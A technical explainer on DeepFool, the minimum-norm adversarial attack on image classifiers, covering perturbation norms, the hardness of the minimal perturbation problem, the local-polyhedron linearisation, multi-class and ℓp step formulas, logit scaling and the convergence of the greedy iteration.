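# DeepFool: finding small adversarial perturbations by approximating a classifier's decision region with a polyhedron

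## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the smallest change that alters a label

DeepFool is an algorithm that looks for the smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced it in *DeepFool* to measure how easily image classifiers fail. Most neural networks can give different labels to two pictures that a person can hardly tell apart, such as "whale" and "turtle" in the paper's opening illustration. Researchers call an input altered to change its label an adversarial example, and a procedure that produces one an attack. These terms come from security, but much of the work with attacks is measurement. The length of the shortest successful change measures how close a classifier is to an error at that input.

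### Logits, regions and gradients

A classifier takes an input x, here usually an image stored as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The logits are written f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and the class with the highest logit is the predicted label. Many networks then convert the logits into probabilities, but this preserves their order and so doesn't change the label.

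An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, so a 32 by 32 colour image is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into decision regions, one for each label. The surface separating them is the decision boundary, where the two highest logits are equal. To change the label, an attack has to move the image across this boundary.

Gradients provide the directions in which to change the image. The gradient of a logit with respect to the input has one number per pixel value, which is the rate at which the logit would rise if that value rose slightly. An attack computes this gradient with the network's weights held fixed, whereas training differentiates with respect to the weights. Evaluating the network once is called a forward pass. Backpropagation then works back through the layers to compute the gradient in a backward pass. Each backward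 pass covers all the pixels but only one output number, so the separate gradients of ten logits take ten backward passes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares more than a hundred attack implementations and measures their computation in forward and backward passes, because one iteration of one attack may use several times as many passes as one iteration of another.

DeepFool and the attacks usually compared with it are white-box methods, meaning the attacker has the network and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

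### Measuring the size of a change

Which change is smallest depends on how size is measured. The perturbation r is the list of amounts added to the pixel values. Its ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, its ℓ₂ norm is the square root of the sum of their squares (ordinary straight-line distance), and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value.

Suppose an image has two pixels with values (0.4, 0.8), and a classifier keeps its label as long as 3x₁ − 4x₂ stays below 0.5. The perturbation r = (0.3, −0.4) moves the image to (0.7, 0.4), exactly on the boundary. Its ℓ₁ norm is 0.7, its ℓ₂ norm is 0.5 and its ℓ∞ norm is 0.4. No perturbation with a smaller ℓ₂ norm reaches the boundary. The smallest perturbation in the ℓ₁ norm lowers only the second pixel, by 0.625, and the smallest in the ℓ∞ norm raises the first pixel and lowers the second by about 0.357 each. The nearest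 point on the boundary is therefore different for each of the three norms.

The same pattern holds for real images, where ℓ₁ favours changes concentrated in few pixels and ℓ∞ spreads a slight change over nearly all of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, motivated the ℓ∞ norm by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react when every pixel changes by less than that. These norms may not match what a person would notice, as Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, though they follow the common practice of using them. The original DeepFool experiments use ℓ₂, but the method adapts to other norms.

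### The minimal perturbation problem

With a norm chosen, the problem takes one line:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x).

A solution r is a minimal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call its length the robustness of the classifier at x; Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call the same quantity the decision boundary distance. (Strictly, two logits tie on the boundary itself, so an attack must go a hair beyond it to be sure of a new label.)

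Published versions of the problem differ in two ways that matter when comparing their results. In targeted versions, the goal is to find the smallest change that produces one particular wrong label. This change can never be smaller than the smallest change that produces any wrong label, which is what DeepFool, an untargeted method, looks for. Some versions also require x + r to remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The DeepFool formulation omits this condition, but Croce and Hein (2020) include it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*.

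The smallest change that alters the label can be found with a line of algebra for the two-pixel classifier above, but it is hard to find for a neural network. The first reason is that the set of inputs with a different label from x is generally not convex. A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Minimising a distance over a convex set is comparatively easy because a point that is nearest among its neighbours is also nearest overall. Here, two inputs with a different label may lie on opposite sides of x, and the segment between them may pass through the region with x's label. Several stretches of boundary can then each contain a point that is nearest among its neighbours, and a local search may stop at one that is not the nearest overall.

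The second reason is the number of pieces. Many networks consist of linear operations and ReLU units, which pass a positive number through and replace a negative one with zero. For any fixed pattern of units that are on or off, the network is linear and the geometry is simple, but n units have up to 2ⁿ such patterns. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a solver for these networks, includes a proof that verifying even simple properties of them is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with size. Marro and Lombardi proved that the attack problem itself, deciding whether some perturbation within a given size changes a ReLU classifier's label, is also NP-complete. Their proof constructs networks that compute Boolean formulas, so that finding an adversarial example means finding values that make the formula true. The theorem concerns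 the worst case, and networks built for a proof need not resemble trained image classifiers, so it does not establish whether the problem is hard for trained classifiers in practice.

Experience with exact solvers suggests that they are. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the network into a set of linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit whose state the allowed perturbations could flip. When the perturbations are small, most units cannot flip and need no variable, which let the solver handle networks with more than 100,000 units. For one classifier of MNIST handwritten digits, it established that 4.38% of test images had an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 and that the rest had none.

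Much of that saving depends on having a small limit. The search for a minimum has no such limit, and in *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) it was manageable only for the smaller MNIST networks. Carlini and colleagues approached the minimum by binary search, repeatedly using the Reluplex solver to check whether an adversarial example existed within a shrinking distance. Their network had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden units. Of 90 searches on its normally trained version, 38 finished for the ℓ∞ norm and 6 for ℓ₁.

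Solvers have improved much since, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still describe neural network verification as "an open problem". The competition uses yes-or-no questions about a fixed set of perturbations, which are easier than finding the nearest boundary point. Its CIFAR-100 benchmark, based on small colour images, uses classifiers of 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and allows about 100 seconds per question. Its largest image classifier, the 138-million-parameter VGG16, has only 18 questions, at an average of 20 minutes each. A single verification can take several days, according to a benchmark description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

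### What an attack's answer is worth

Practical attacks are therefore heuristics, and they give only an upper bound on the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. If an attack finds one of length 0.5, the minimum is at most 0.5, but a perturbation of length 0.3 might also work. A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance.

On networks small enough for an exact solver, the bounds can be quite tight. Marro and Lombardi ran seven heuristics, including DeepFool, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of roughly 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and kept the nearest adversarial example that any of them found. Its ℓ∞ distance exceeded the true minimum by 2% to 5% on average. The experiments took about 45,000 core-hours, and the solver still failed to establish the optimum for 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 ones. The averages exclude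 these examples, which may well be the harder ones.

Carlini and colleagues compared their proven minima with the results of the Carlini–Wagner attack alone, which is slower and more thorough than DeepFool, and found its ℓ∞ perturbations about 12% too long on average. In many instances, the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter. This happened because, as expected from the geometry, gradient descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a local minimum.

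Nobody can repeat this check directly on large networks, because the exact minimum perturbations are unknown. Croce and Hein found that attacks "sometimes drastically overestimate" the minimum, which becomes clear when another attack finds a much smaller perturbation. Cinà and colleagues also compare attacks, and for each image they use the smallest perturbation any of their attacks found as an estimate of the minimum. This is sensible, but the estimate is still an upper bound, like the result of any single attack.

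When an attack needs larger perturbations on one network than on another, the first network may be more robust, or the attack may have worked badly on it, so a poor attack can be mistaken for a robust network. Tjeng and colleagues point out that new attacks later defeated several defences that had looked successful when published.

### Smallest change or any change within a budget

DeepFool is a minimum-norm attack, which means it tries to find the smallest successful perturbation for each input. A fixed-budget attack instead sets a maximum size in advance, often called ε, and looks for any misclassification within it, usually by making the classifier's error as large as possible. This tends to use up the budget and end well inside the wrong region, while a minimum-norm attack stops just across the decision boundary. In an example from *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural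 Networks* (2019), a search that minimised the loss for a wrong label under a distance limit returned an adversarial image at distance 0.494 from the original, although one existed at 0.178.

Fixed-budget attacks are well suited to estimating robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right when perturbations up to ε are allowed, but they need a new run for each ε. A minimum-norm attack can estimate it for every ε from a single run, which gives a distance for each image. The estimate is the share of all images that are correctly classified and have a distance greater than ε. A fixed-budget attack can also estimate the minimum distance through a binary search over ε, though each step of the search requires another run.

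### From slow optimisation to DeepFool

The minimum-norm problem is the older of the two. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples and posed the targeted version of the problem, using the ℓ₂ norm and keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. They judged the exact problem hard to solve, so they instead minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the target label. They did this for one weight at a time with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and adjusted the weight in an outer search until the label changed. The procedure would be exact if the loss were convex, but for neural networks it is an approximation. It still produced adversarial examples that were visually hard to distinguish from the originals, for every sample they tried on every network they studied.

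It was also slow because each image required a series of optimisations. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted many adversarial examples to train on, so they proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and takes a single step of fixed size along its signs. They based the method on the argument that adversarial examples exist because networks behave almost linearly. In a linear function of thousands of pixels, many tiny changes, each within the ℓ∞ limit, can add up to a large change in the output.

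Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found penalised optimisation too slow for large datasets and the gradient-step method too coarse to measure the distance to the boundary. They wanted perturbations at least as small as those from penalised optimisation, with an amount of computation closer to that of a few gradient steps, partly because a crude attack could mislead researchers about which classifiers were robust. Like the gradient-step method, DeepFool treats the network as linear, but only near the current point, and it recomputes this approximation after every step. They noted that the procedure is greedy and "not guaranteed to converge to the optimal perturbation".

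## How gradients turn a decision region into a polyhedron

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the smallest change to an input that alters its label. DeepFool approximates a neural network as linear near the current input, so it can apply the same formula.

### Two classes and one hyperplane

A classifier with two labels needs only one score f(x) and can take the label from its sign. In the simplest case the score is affine, f(x) = w·x + b, where w contains one weight per pixel value, b is a constant, and the dot product w·x is the sum of each weight times its pixel value. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. This set is a hyperplane, which is a line when there are two pixel values and a plane when there are three. The gradient of f is w at every point and is perpendicular to the hyperplane.

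Adding a perturbation r to an image x₀ changes the score by w·r, so r reaches the boundary exactly when w·r = −f(x₀). Many perturbations do this. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| ≤ ‖w‖₂‖r‖₂, limits how short they can be: each has a length of at least |f(x₀)|/‖w‖₂. Only a perturbation that points along w, or directly against it, can be that short. This leaves one solution:

r = −f(x₀) w / ‖w‖₂².

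The formula gives the perturbation that takes x₀ to its orthogonal projection onto the hyperplane. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 34 Min-Distance Attacks*, splits it into a direction, w/‖w‖₂, and a step size, f(x₀)/‖w‖₂. The earlier two-pixel classifier has the score 3u − 4v − 0.5 for pixel values u and v, which is −2.5 at the image (0.4, 0.8). Since w = (3, −4) has length 5, the formula gives the same shortest perturbation as before, r = 2.5 × (3, −4)/25 = (0.3, −0.4), with length 0.5.

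The distance to the boundary is the score divided by the fastest rate at which the score can change. An image with a large score may still be close to the boundary if the gradient is steep.

The direction matters more as the number of pixels grows. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random perturbation's length lies along w, and the rest doesn't change a linear classifier's output. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, proved that random ℓ₂ noise must be on the order of √d times as long as the projection to change a linear classifier's label with a given small probability. For a 32 by 32 colour image, √d is about 55.

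### Several classes

With more classes, each class k has its own affine logit fₖ(x) = wₖ·x + bₖ. Suppose the current label of x₀ is class 1. The label stays the same as long as f₁ is at least as high as every other logit. For each other class k, the hyperplane fₖ = f₁ divides the space in two, and x₀ lies in the half where f₁ is higher. The decision region is the intersection of these half-spaces, which is a convex polyhedron. Each of its flat faces corresponds to one other class.

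An attack has to get out of this polyhedron. The set of points outside it is not convex, but here that does no harm. One rival overtaking class 1 is enough to change the label, so the outside is a union of half-spaces, one for each rival. Any point outside belongs to at least one of them. It is therefore at least as far from x₀ as that half-space is, and so at least as far as the nearest half-space. Projecting x₀ onto the nearest hyperplane achieves exactly this distance, which is

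the minimum over k ≠ 1 of |fₖ(x₀) − f₁(x₀)| / ‖wₖ − w₁‖₂.

Each term is the two-class distance with fₖ − f₁ as the score, so a problem over a non-convex set reduces to one division per rival class and picking the smallest result. The same argument works when the perturbed image must also have valid pixel values. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) solves this constrained problem separately for each rival class and takes the smallest resulting perturbation. This method is exact for linear classifiers.

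The nearest hyperplane contributes a face to the polyhedron, because any other hyperplane that crossed the path from x₀ to the projected point would be nearer. At the projected point, class 1 and the chosen rival therefore tie for the highest logit, and slightly beyond it the classifier outputs the rival's label.

A targeted attack has to satisfy several constraints at once. To produce the label t, the logit of class t must be higher than all the others, so the target region is an intersection of half-spaces. Its nearest point may be on an edge where several hyperplanes meet, and projecting onto the hyperplanes one at a time can miss it. An untargeted attack needs only the largest rival logit to reach the current class's logit. Chan's slides write the untargeted constraint with the smallest rival logit, which would require every rival to overtake the current class.

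### The local polyhedron

The decision regions of a neural network are not usually polyhedra with one face per rival class. DeepFool approximates them by linearising each logit difference gₖ(x) = fₖ(x) − f₁(x) at the current point xᵢ:

gₖ(x) ≈ gₖ(xᵢ) + ∇gₖ(xᵢ)·(x − xᵢ).

The points where the right-hand side is zero or less form a half-space, and the intersection of these half-spaces over all rivals is the local polyhedron. The gradient ∇gₖ(xᵢ), which is the difference between two logit gradients, plays the part of wₖ − w₁. For each rival, the attack divides the logit gap |gₖ(xᵢ)| by the length of this gradient and selects the class l with the smallest result. It then takes the step

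r = |gₗ(xᵢ)| ∇gₗ(xᵢ) / ‖∇gₗ(xᵢ)‖₂².

The step has no minus sign because gₗ is negative while class l scores below the predicted class, and moving along the gradient of gₗ raises it towards zero. DeepFool recomputes the step at each new point until the label changes.

Equation 10 of the DeepFool paper, which defines the local polyhedron, contains a misprint. It multiplies the gradient by x instead of by the displacement x − xᵢ, which moves the hyperplane unless the gradient is perpendicular to xᵢ. For the two-pixel classifier at (0.4, 0.8), the correct expression is −2.5 + 3(u − 0.4) − 4(v − 0.8). This simplifies to 3u − 4v − 0.5, which matches the classifier's own score because the classifier is affine. The printed version gives −2.5 + 3u − 4v, which puts the boundary 0.9 from the point instead of 0.5. Croce and Hein use the displacement in their equation 5, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues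 also use it when they illustrate the two-class case. The misprint doesn't affect the algorithm, because its steps depend only on the gap and the gradient at xᵢ.

### Where the linearisation is exact

In a ReLU network, the inputs that share the same pattern of active units form a linear piece, on which the network is affine. Croce and Hein point out that the network's linearisation is therefore exact near the current point.

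If the projected point is in the same linear piece as xᵢ, it lies on the true decision boundary. If that piece also contains the whole ball around xᵢ that just touches the nearest hyperplane, no boundary point is closer to xᵢ than the projected point. When this happens at the original image, DeepFool finds the minimal perturbation in one step, apart from the small push needed to cross the boundary.

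Outside the piece, the prediction can be wrong in either direction. Consider a network with a single input value x and the logit difference

g(x) = x − 2 − 0.5 max(0, x − 1),

where max(0, x − 1) is a ReLU unit that switches on at x = 1. At x = 0 the difference is −2 and its slope is 1, so the linearisation puts the boundary at x = 2. But the slope falls to 0.5 once the unit is on, and the true boundary is at x = 3. If the last term had a plus sign, the slope would rise to 1.5 and the boundary would be at about 1.67. The two networks have the same value and gradient at x = 0, so an attack that measures only these cannot tell them apart. (For smooth units such as tanh there are no linear pieces, and the error generally grows with the square of the distance from xᵢ.)

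Some evidence supports modeling the decision boundaries of real image classifiers as flat. Franceschi and colleagues called a boundary locally approximately flat if, around its closest point to the image, it lies between two hyperplanes parallel to the tangent at that point. They plotted cross-sections of the boundary of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier, along random directions and found very little curvature. They also used the flat model, with distances to the boundary computed by DeepFool, to predict the amount of random noise needed to change VGG-19's labels for 200 ImageNet images. The predictions were close to the measured amounts for every norm they tried.

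This supports a weaker claim than a single projection requires. The gradient at the image must also give the right direction and distance to the boundary, which a flat boundary does not guarantee. For that, the logit difference has to change at a steady rate between the image and the boundary. In the example with one input value, the boundary is a single point and cannot curve, yet the linearisation still misplaces it.

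### An example with three classes

Suppose a classifier labels a two-pixel image as class 1. The logit for class 2 is 2 below that of class 1, and the difference between the two logits has gradient (1, 0). The logit for class 3 is 5 below that of class 1, and their difference has gradient (3, 4). These gradients have lengths 1 and 5, so the face for class 2 is 2/1 = 2 away from the image and the face for class 3 is 5/5 = 1 away.

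Class 3 has the lowest logit of the three, but its face is the nearest because its gradient is so much steeper. The step is

r = (5/25) × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8),

which has length 1. It raises the logit difference for class 3 by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, exactly enough to close the gap. Class 2 gains only 0.6 and still trails by 1.4.

An attack that considered only the runner-up would have headed for class 2 and needed a step twice as long. Many practical versions still restrict the choice of classes, because an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 of them and checking every face requires a gradient for each. The DeepFool implementations in CleverHans and Foolbox, two software libraries of attacks, consider only the ten highest-scoring classes by default. According to Foolbox's documentation, a small number is "usually sufficient and much faster". Speed is also the reason given in the CleverHans code.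 Croce and Hein go further in a version of their own attack for datasets with many classes. Each run follows the hyperplane of one chosen class, the runner-up first, so each step needs the gradient of only one logit difference.

*Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) uses the ratio of gap to gradient length without taking a step. It studies quantisation, the rounding of a network's weights to fewer bits to save memory. Dividing the change in a logit gap by the same gradient length estimates how far the rounding has moved the boundary. If this shift is large compared with the distance from an image to the boundary, the image's label may change. Kiselev applies these measures to the two highest-scoring classes. In the three-class example, that would give a distance of 2, although a change of length 1 is enough to alter the label.

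How often a restriction of this kind misses the nearest face depends on the network. The shortcut is plausible because a class far down the ranking needs a proportionally steeper gradient for its face to be the nearest, but this can still happen.

### Other norms

The orthogonal projection is the shortest step in the ℓ₂ norm. For other norms, Hölder's inequality takes the place of Cauchy–Schwarz:

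|w·r| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖r‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

If w is the gradient of a logit difference and m is the gap to close, a step r that reaches the hyperplane satisfies w·r = m. Its size ‖r‖_p is therefore at least m/‖w‖_q, where the ℓ_q norm is the dual of the ℓ_p norm. The ℓ₂ norm is its own dual, and ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ are duals of each other.

A step achieves this bound if each entry has the same sign as the matching entry of w and a magnitude proportional to that entry's absolute value raised to the power q − 1. With the right scale, the entries are

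rⱼ = m |wⱼ|^(q−1) sign(wⱼ) / ‖w‖_q^q.

Multiplying each entry by wⱼ and adding the results gives m, as required. DeepFool therefore adapts to another norm by comparing the distances m/‖w‖_q to choose a face and using this formula for the step. With p = 2, both formulas reduce to the earlier versions.

The power q − 1 equals 1/(p − 1) and determines how the change is spread over the image. When p is large, this power is close to zero, so pixels with large and small gradients change by nearly the same amount. In the ℓ∞ norm, every pixel with a nonzero gradient changes by exactly m/‖w‖₁. As p approaches 1, the power grows without limit, and the change concentrates in the pixels with the largest gradients.

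Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues include p = 1 in the range of their formula, but the formula doesn't work there because q is infinite. Franceschi and colleagues treat p = 1 separately. The best step then changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, and the distance is m/‖w‖∞. In their proof, a ball around the image grows until it touches the hyperplane. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube, which can always touch first at a corner, where every pixel has changed by the same amount. The ℓ₁ ball is a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, so only one pixel has changed at each corner.

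For the three-class example, the distances and steps are as follows.

| Norm | Distance to class 2 | Distance to class 3 | Step to the nearest face |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 2 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (0, 1.25) |
| ℓ₂ | 2 | 5/5 = 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | 5/7 ≈ 0.714 | (5/7, 5/7) |

All three steps add 5 to the logit difference for class 3. The choice of norm can also change which face is nearest. If class 2 trailed by only 0.8, its face would be 0.8 away in every norm, which is nearer than the face for class 3 in ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, but not in ℓ∞.

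### Logits, probabilities and scale

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes neither the labels nor the local polyhedron. Each gap and each gradient is multiplied by that number, so the linearised difference is zero at the same points, and the factor cancels when the attack divides one by the other. Adding a constant to every logit also has no effect, because the constant cancels in the differences. Croce and Hein prove that their fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which uses the same hyperplanes, is unaffected by either change.

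Attacks that follow the gradient of the training loss can fail when the logits are scaled up. For cross-entropy loss, this gradient is a sum of the gradients of the logit differences, weighted by the probabilities of the wrong classes. Scaling up the logits of a correctly classified image pushes these probabilities towards zero. Eventually, rounding makes the computed gradient exactly zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

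Croce and Hein showed the effect on a CIFAR-10 network from a proposed defence, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network had a robust accuracy of 90.2% against projected gradient descent (PGD), a fixed-budget attack that takes repeated steps along the loss gradient. Dividing the logits by a million, which changes no label, was alone enough to lower this to 12.9%, and using larger steps as well lowered it to 2.5%. FAB reduced the original network's robust accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling, but it differs from PGD in several other ways, so this result cannot be credited to scale invariance alone.

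DeepFool would lose its invariance if it linearised probabilities instead of logits. The original paper calls fₖ the classifier's output for class k, which could mean either, and later descriptions differ. CleverHans linearises logits, and so does Foolbox by default. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) and *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) instead describe the outputs as softmax probabilities, which are the exponentiated logits divided by their sum.

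The logits and the softmax probabilities give the same decision boundary, but their linearisations differ because softmax is nonlinear. With two classes and a logit gap of m whose gradient has length 1, linearising the logits gives a distance of m, whereas linearising the probabilities gives sinh(m) = (eᵐ − e⁻ᵐ)/2. The two distances nearly agree for small gaps, but the second is 3.6 at m = 2 and 74 at m = 5. A confident classifier's probabilities hardly change near the image, so linearising them puts the boundary far away.

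This can also change which face the attack chooses, as the three-class example shows. Suppose that the logits are affine, so that the nearest boundary point is at distance 1. The probabilities of the three classes are about 0.876, 0.119 and 0.006. Linearising their differences puts the face for class 2 at a distance of 3.4 and the face for class 3 at 6.1, so the attack selects class 2. Its step of about (3.39, 0.27) changes the label to class 3 instead, and is 3.4 times as long as necessary.

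Taking logarithms of the probabilities removes the problem. The logarithm of a class's probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every class, so the difference between two classes' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, and the gradients of these differences are also equal. Foolbox offers cross-entropy as an alternative to logits. The cross-entropy for a class is minus its log-probability, so using pairwise differences of cross-entropies gives the same polyhedron. Someone with access only to a network's probabilities can therefore recover the logit version of DeepFool, unless the probabilities have already been rounded to 0 or 1.

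## The greedy iteration from the input to the boundary

A neural network is rarely affine all the way to the decision boundary, so one projection may not reach it. If it doesn't, DeepFool recomputes the logits and gradients at the new point, builds a new polyhedron and takes another step.

### The algorithm line by line

The algorithm takes an image x and a classifier. It sets x₀ = x and records the predicted label, which is again class 1 here. It then repeats four operations for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, as long as xᵢ keeps that label:

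1. Compute the logit difference gₖ(xᵢ) and its gradient for every other class k.
2. Find the class l whose face of the local polyhedron is the nearest.
3. Compute the step rᵢ that projects xᵢ onto that face.
4. Move to xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + rᵢ.

The loop ends as soon as the label changes, even if the new class is not l. The algorithm then returns the sum of the steps, r = r₀ + r₁ + …. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply this sum by 1.02, a factor called the overshoot, because the steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it. They describe the overshoot in the text, but their pseudocode returns the plain sum. *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks* (Moosavi Dezfooli, 2019) avoids the issue in the theory by counting a perturbation that ends exactly on the boundary as a change of label.

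The three-class example from the previous section shows why the polyhedron has to be rebuilt. Class 2 trailed by 2 with gradient (1, 0), and class 3 trailed by 5 with gradient (3, 4). Let u and v be the total changes to the two pixels, and suppose that the difference for class 3 now curves:

g₂ = u − 2 and g₃ = 5z − 5 − 2z², where z = 0.6u + 0.8v.

The gaps and gradients at the original image are the same as before, so the first step is again (0.6, 0.8). This step reached the boundary for the affine classifier, but here class 3 still trails by 2 after the step. The length of its gradient has fallen from 5 to 1, so the face for class 3 in the new polyhedron is 2 away, while the face for class 2 is 1.4 away. The second step is therefore (1.4, 0), which reaches the boundary with class 2 at (2, 0.8). The overshoot moves the point to (2.04, 0.816), where the label is class 2.

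### What "greedy" means

The total perturbation in this example has length 2.15 before the overshoot, but (2, 0), with length 2, would also have reached the boundary. The 0.8 added to the second pixel is left over from a step toward class 3, and no later step removes it. Class 3 can never overtake class 1 here because g₃ never rises above −1.875.

DeepFool is greedy because each step is the shortest one from the current point to the nearest face of the current polyhedron, regardless of where x₀ is. If the algorithm received x₁ as a new image, it would take the same remaining steps. Later steps may happen to cancel part of an earlier detour, but the algorithm doesn't try to shorten the total perturbation.

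### Newton's method with thousands of unknowns

With two classes, DeepFool looks for a point where a single score f(x) is zero. When x is one number, Newton's method does this by replacing the curve with its tangent and moving to the point where the tangent reaches zero. An image has thousands of pixel values, but there is still only one equation to satisfy, so the problem is underdetermined. The linearised equation

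f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ)·r = 0

has a whole hyperplane of solutions, and DeepFool takes the shortest of them, the orthogonal projection. This version of Newton's method is known as the normal flow method, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues refer to a 1990 paper by Walker and Watson for an analysis of its convergence. The step is perpendicular to the surface on which f keeps its current value. That surface passes through xᵢ and need not be parallel to the decision boundary, where f is zero.

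The same step is also a form of gradient descent. If f starts out positive, each step is the negative gradient multiplied by f(xᵢ)/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂². This formula sets the step size, so the user has no learning rate to choose. Each step has length |f(xᵢ)|/‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂, so for a given score the steps get longer as the gradient shrinks, whereas with a fixed learning rate they would get shorter. The longer steps cross flat regions quickly but can also move the image much too far.

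Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare the multiclass algorithm to sequential convex programming, which handles a difficult constrained problem by repeatedly linearising the constraints at the current point and solving the easier problem that results. In DeepFool, each rival class gives one linearised constraint, and the algorithm finds the shortest step for each and takes the shortest of these. A direct application of sequential convex programming to the minimal perturbation problem would minimise the distance from x₀ in every round, whereas DeepFool minimises the distance from xᵢ. In the example above, minimising the distance from x₀ to the second round's face for class 2 would have given the optimum, (2, 0).

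### A run that never crosses

Take the score f(x) = x² − 2 with a single input value, starting from x = 3. The score is positive there, and the nearest boundary point is √2 ≈ 1.4142.

| Point | Score | Length of the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 1.1667 |
| 1.8333 | 1.3611 | 0.3712 |
| 1.4621 | 0.1378 | 0.0471 |
| 1.4150 | 0.0022 | 0.0008 |
| 1.4142 | 0.0000006 | 0.0000002 |

Each of the later steps roughly doubles the number of correct digits, but the score never becomes negative. This curve bends upwards and so lies above all its tangents, which means it is still above zero where a tangent reaches zero. With exact arithmetic, the loop in the pseudocode would therefore never end.

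The sum of the steps approaches −1.5858. Multiplying it by 1.02 gives −1.6175, which puts the final point at about 1.382. The score there is −0.089, so the label has changed. The extra movement is 2% of the whole perturbation, however small the last step was. For an image, it continues along the straight line from x₀ through the last iterate, so it normally crosses the boundary, but it may not if the line only grazes the boundary.

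The authors' code avoids the endless loop by applying the overshoot during the run. In the Python version, a copy of which CausalLearning hosts on GitHub, each iteration sets the image to x₀ plus 1.02 times the sum of the steps so far. The code tests the label and computes the next gradients at this point. It adds 0.0001 to the length of each step for numerical stability. The documentation describes the overshoot as a termination criterion "to prevent vanishing updates".

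This algorithm differs slightly from the printed one and does better on the example. Its iterates are 1.810, 1.450 and 1.4138, and it stops after three steps because the last point is just past √2. The total change is 1.5862, compared with 1.6175 when the overshoot comes after convergence. The improvement depends on where the iterates cross the boundary, so it will not always be this large.

### Why the steps shrink so quickly

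The doubling of correct digits follows from two assumptions about the score, both of which must hold throughout a convex region containing all the iterates. The first is that the score's gradient is β-Lipschitz, meaning that the gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between them, which limits how sharply the score can bend. The second is that the gradient's length is at least some positive number ζ.

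The first assumption limits the error of a linearisation to β/2 times the squared distance from the point where it was made. Let sₙ be the length of the step from xₙ to xₙ₊₁. DeepFool chooses this step so that the linearisation is zero at xₙ₊₁, which means that whatever score remains there is linearisation error:

|f(xₙ₊₁)| ≤ (β/2) sₙ².

The next step has length |f(xₙ₊₁)|/‖∇f(xₙ₊₁)‖₂. Since the denominator is at least ζ,

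sₙ₊₁ ≤ (β/2ζ) sₙ².

Let q = βs₀/(2ζ). If q is less than 1, meaning the first step is shorter than 2ζ/β, the inequality gives s₁ ≤ q s₀, s₂ ≤ q³ s₀, s₃ ≤ q⁷ s₀ and so on. The steps add up to at most s₀/(1 − q), so the points converge to a limit where the score is zero. The assumptions therefore only need to hold within a distance of s₀/(1 − q) from x₀. The limit is a boundary point within that distance, so the existence of one doesn't have to be assumed.

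For f(x) = x² − 2, the gradient is 2x, so β is 2. All the points lie between √2 and 3, where the gradient is at least 2.83, so ζ is 2.83. The first step is 1.17, well under the limit of 2ζ/β = 2.83. By the inequality, the next three steps are at most 0.481, 0.0487 and 0.00079, and their actual lengths are 0.371, 0.0471 and 0.00078.

The argument also covers several classes if β and ζ apply to all the logit differences. After a step towards class l, the face for class l is at most (β/2ζ)sₙ² away, and the algorithm switches to another class only if that class's face is nearer. In the three-class example, the second step was longer than the first because the condition failed. The logit difference for class 3 had β = 4 and a gradient of length 1 after the first step, so the condition required a first step shorter than 0.5.

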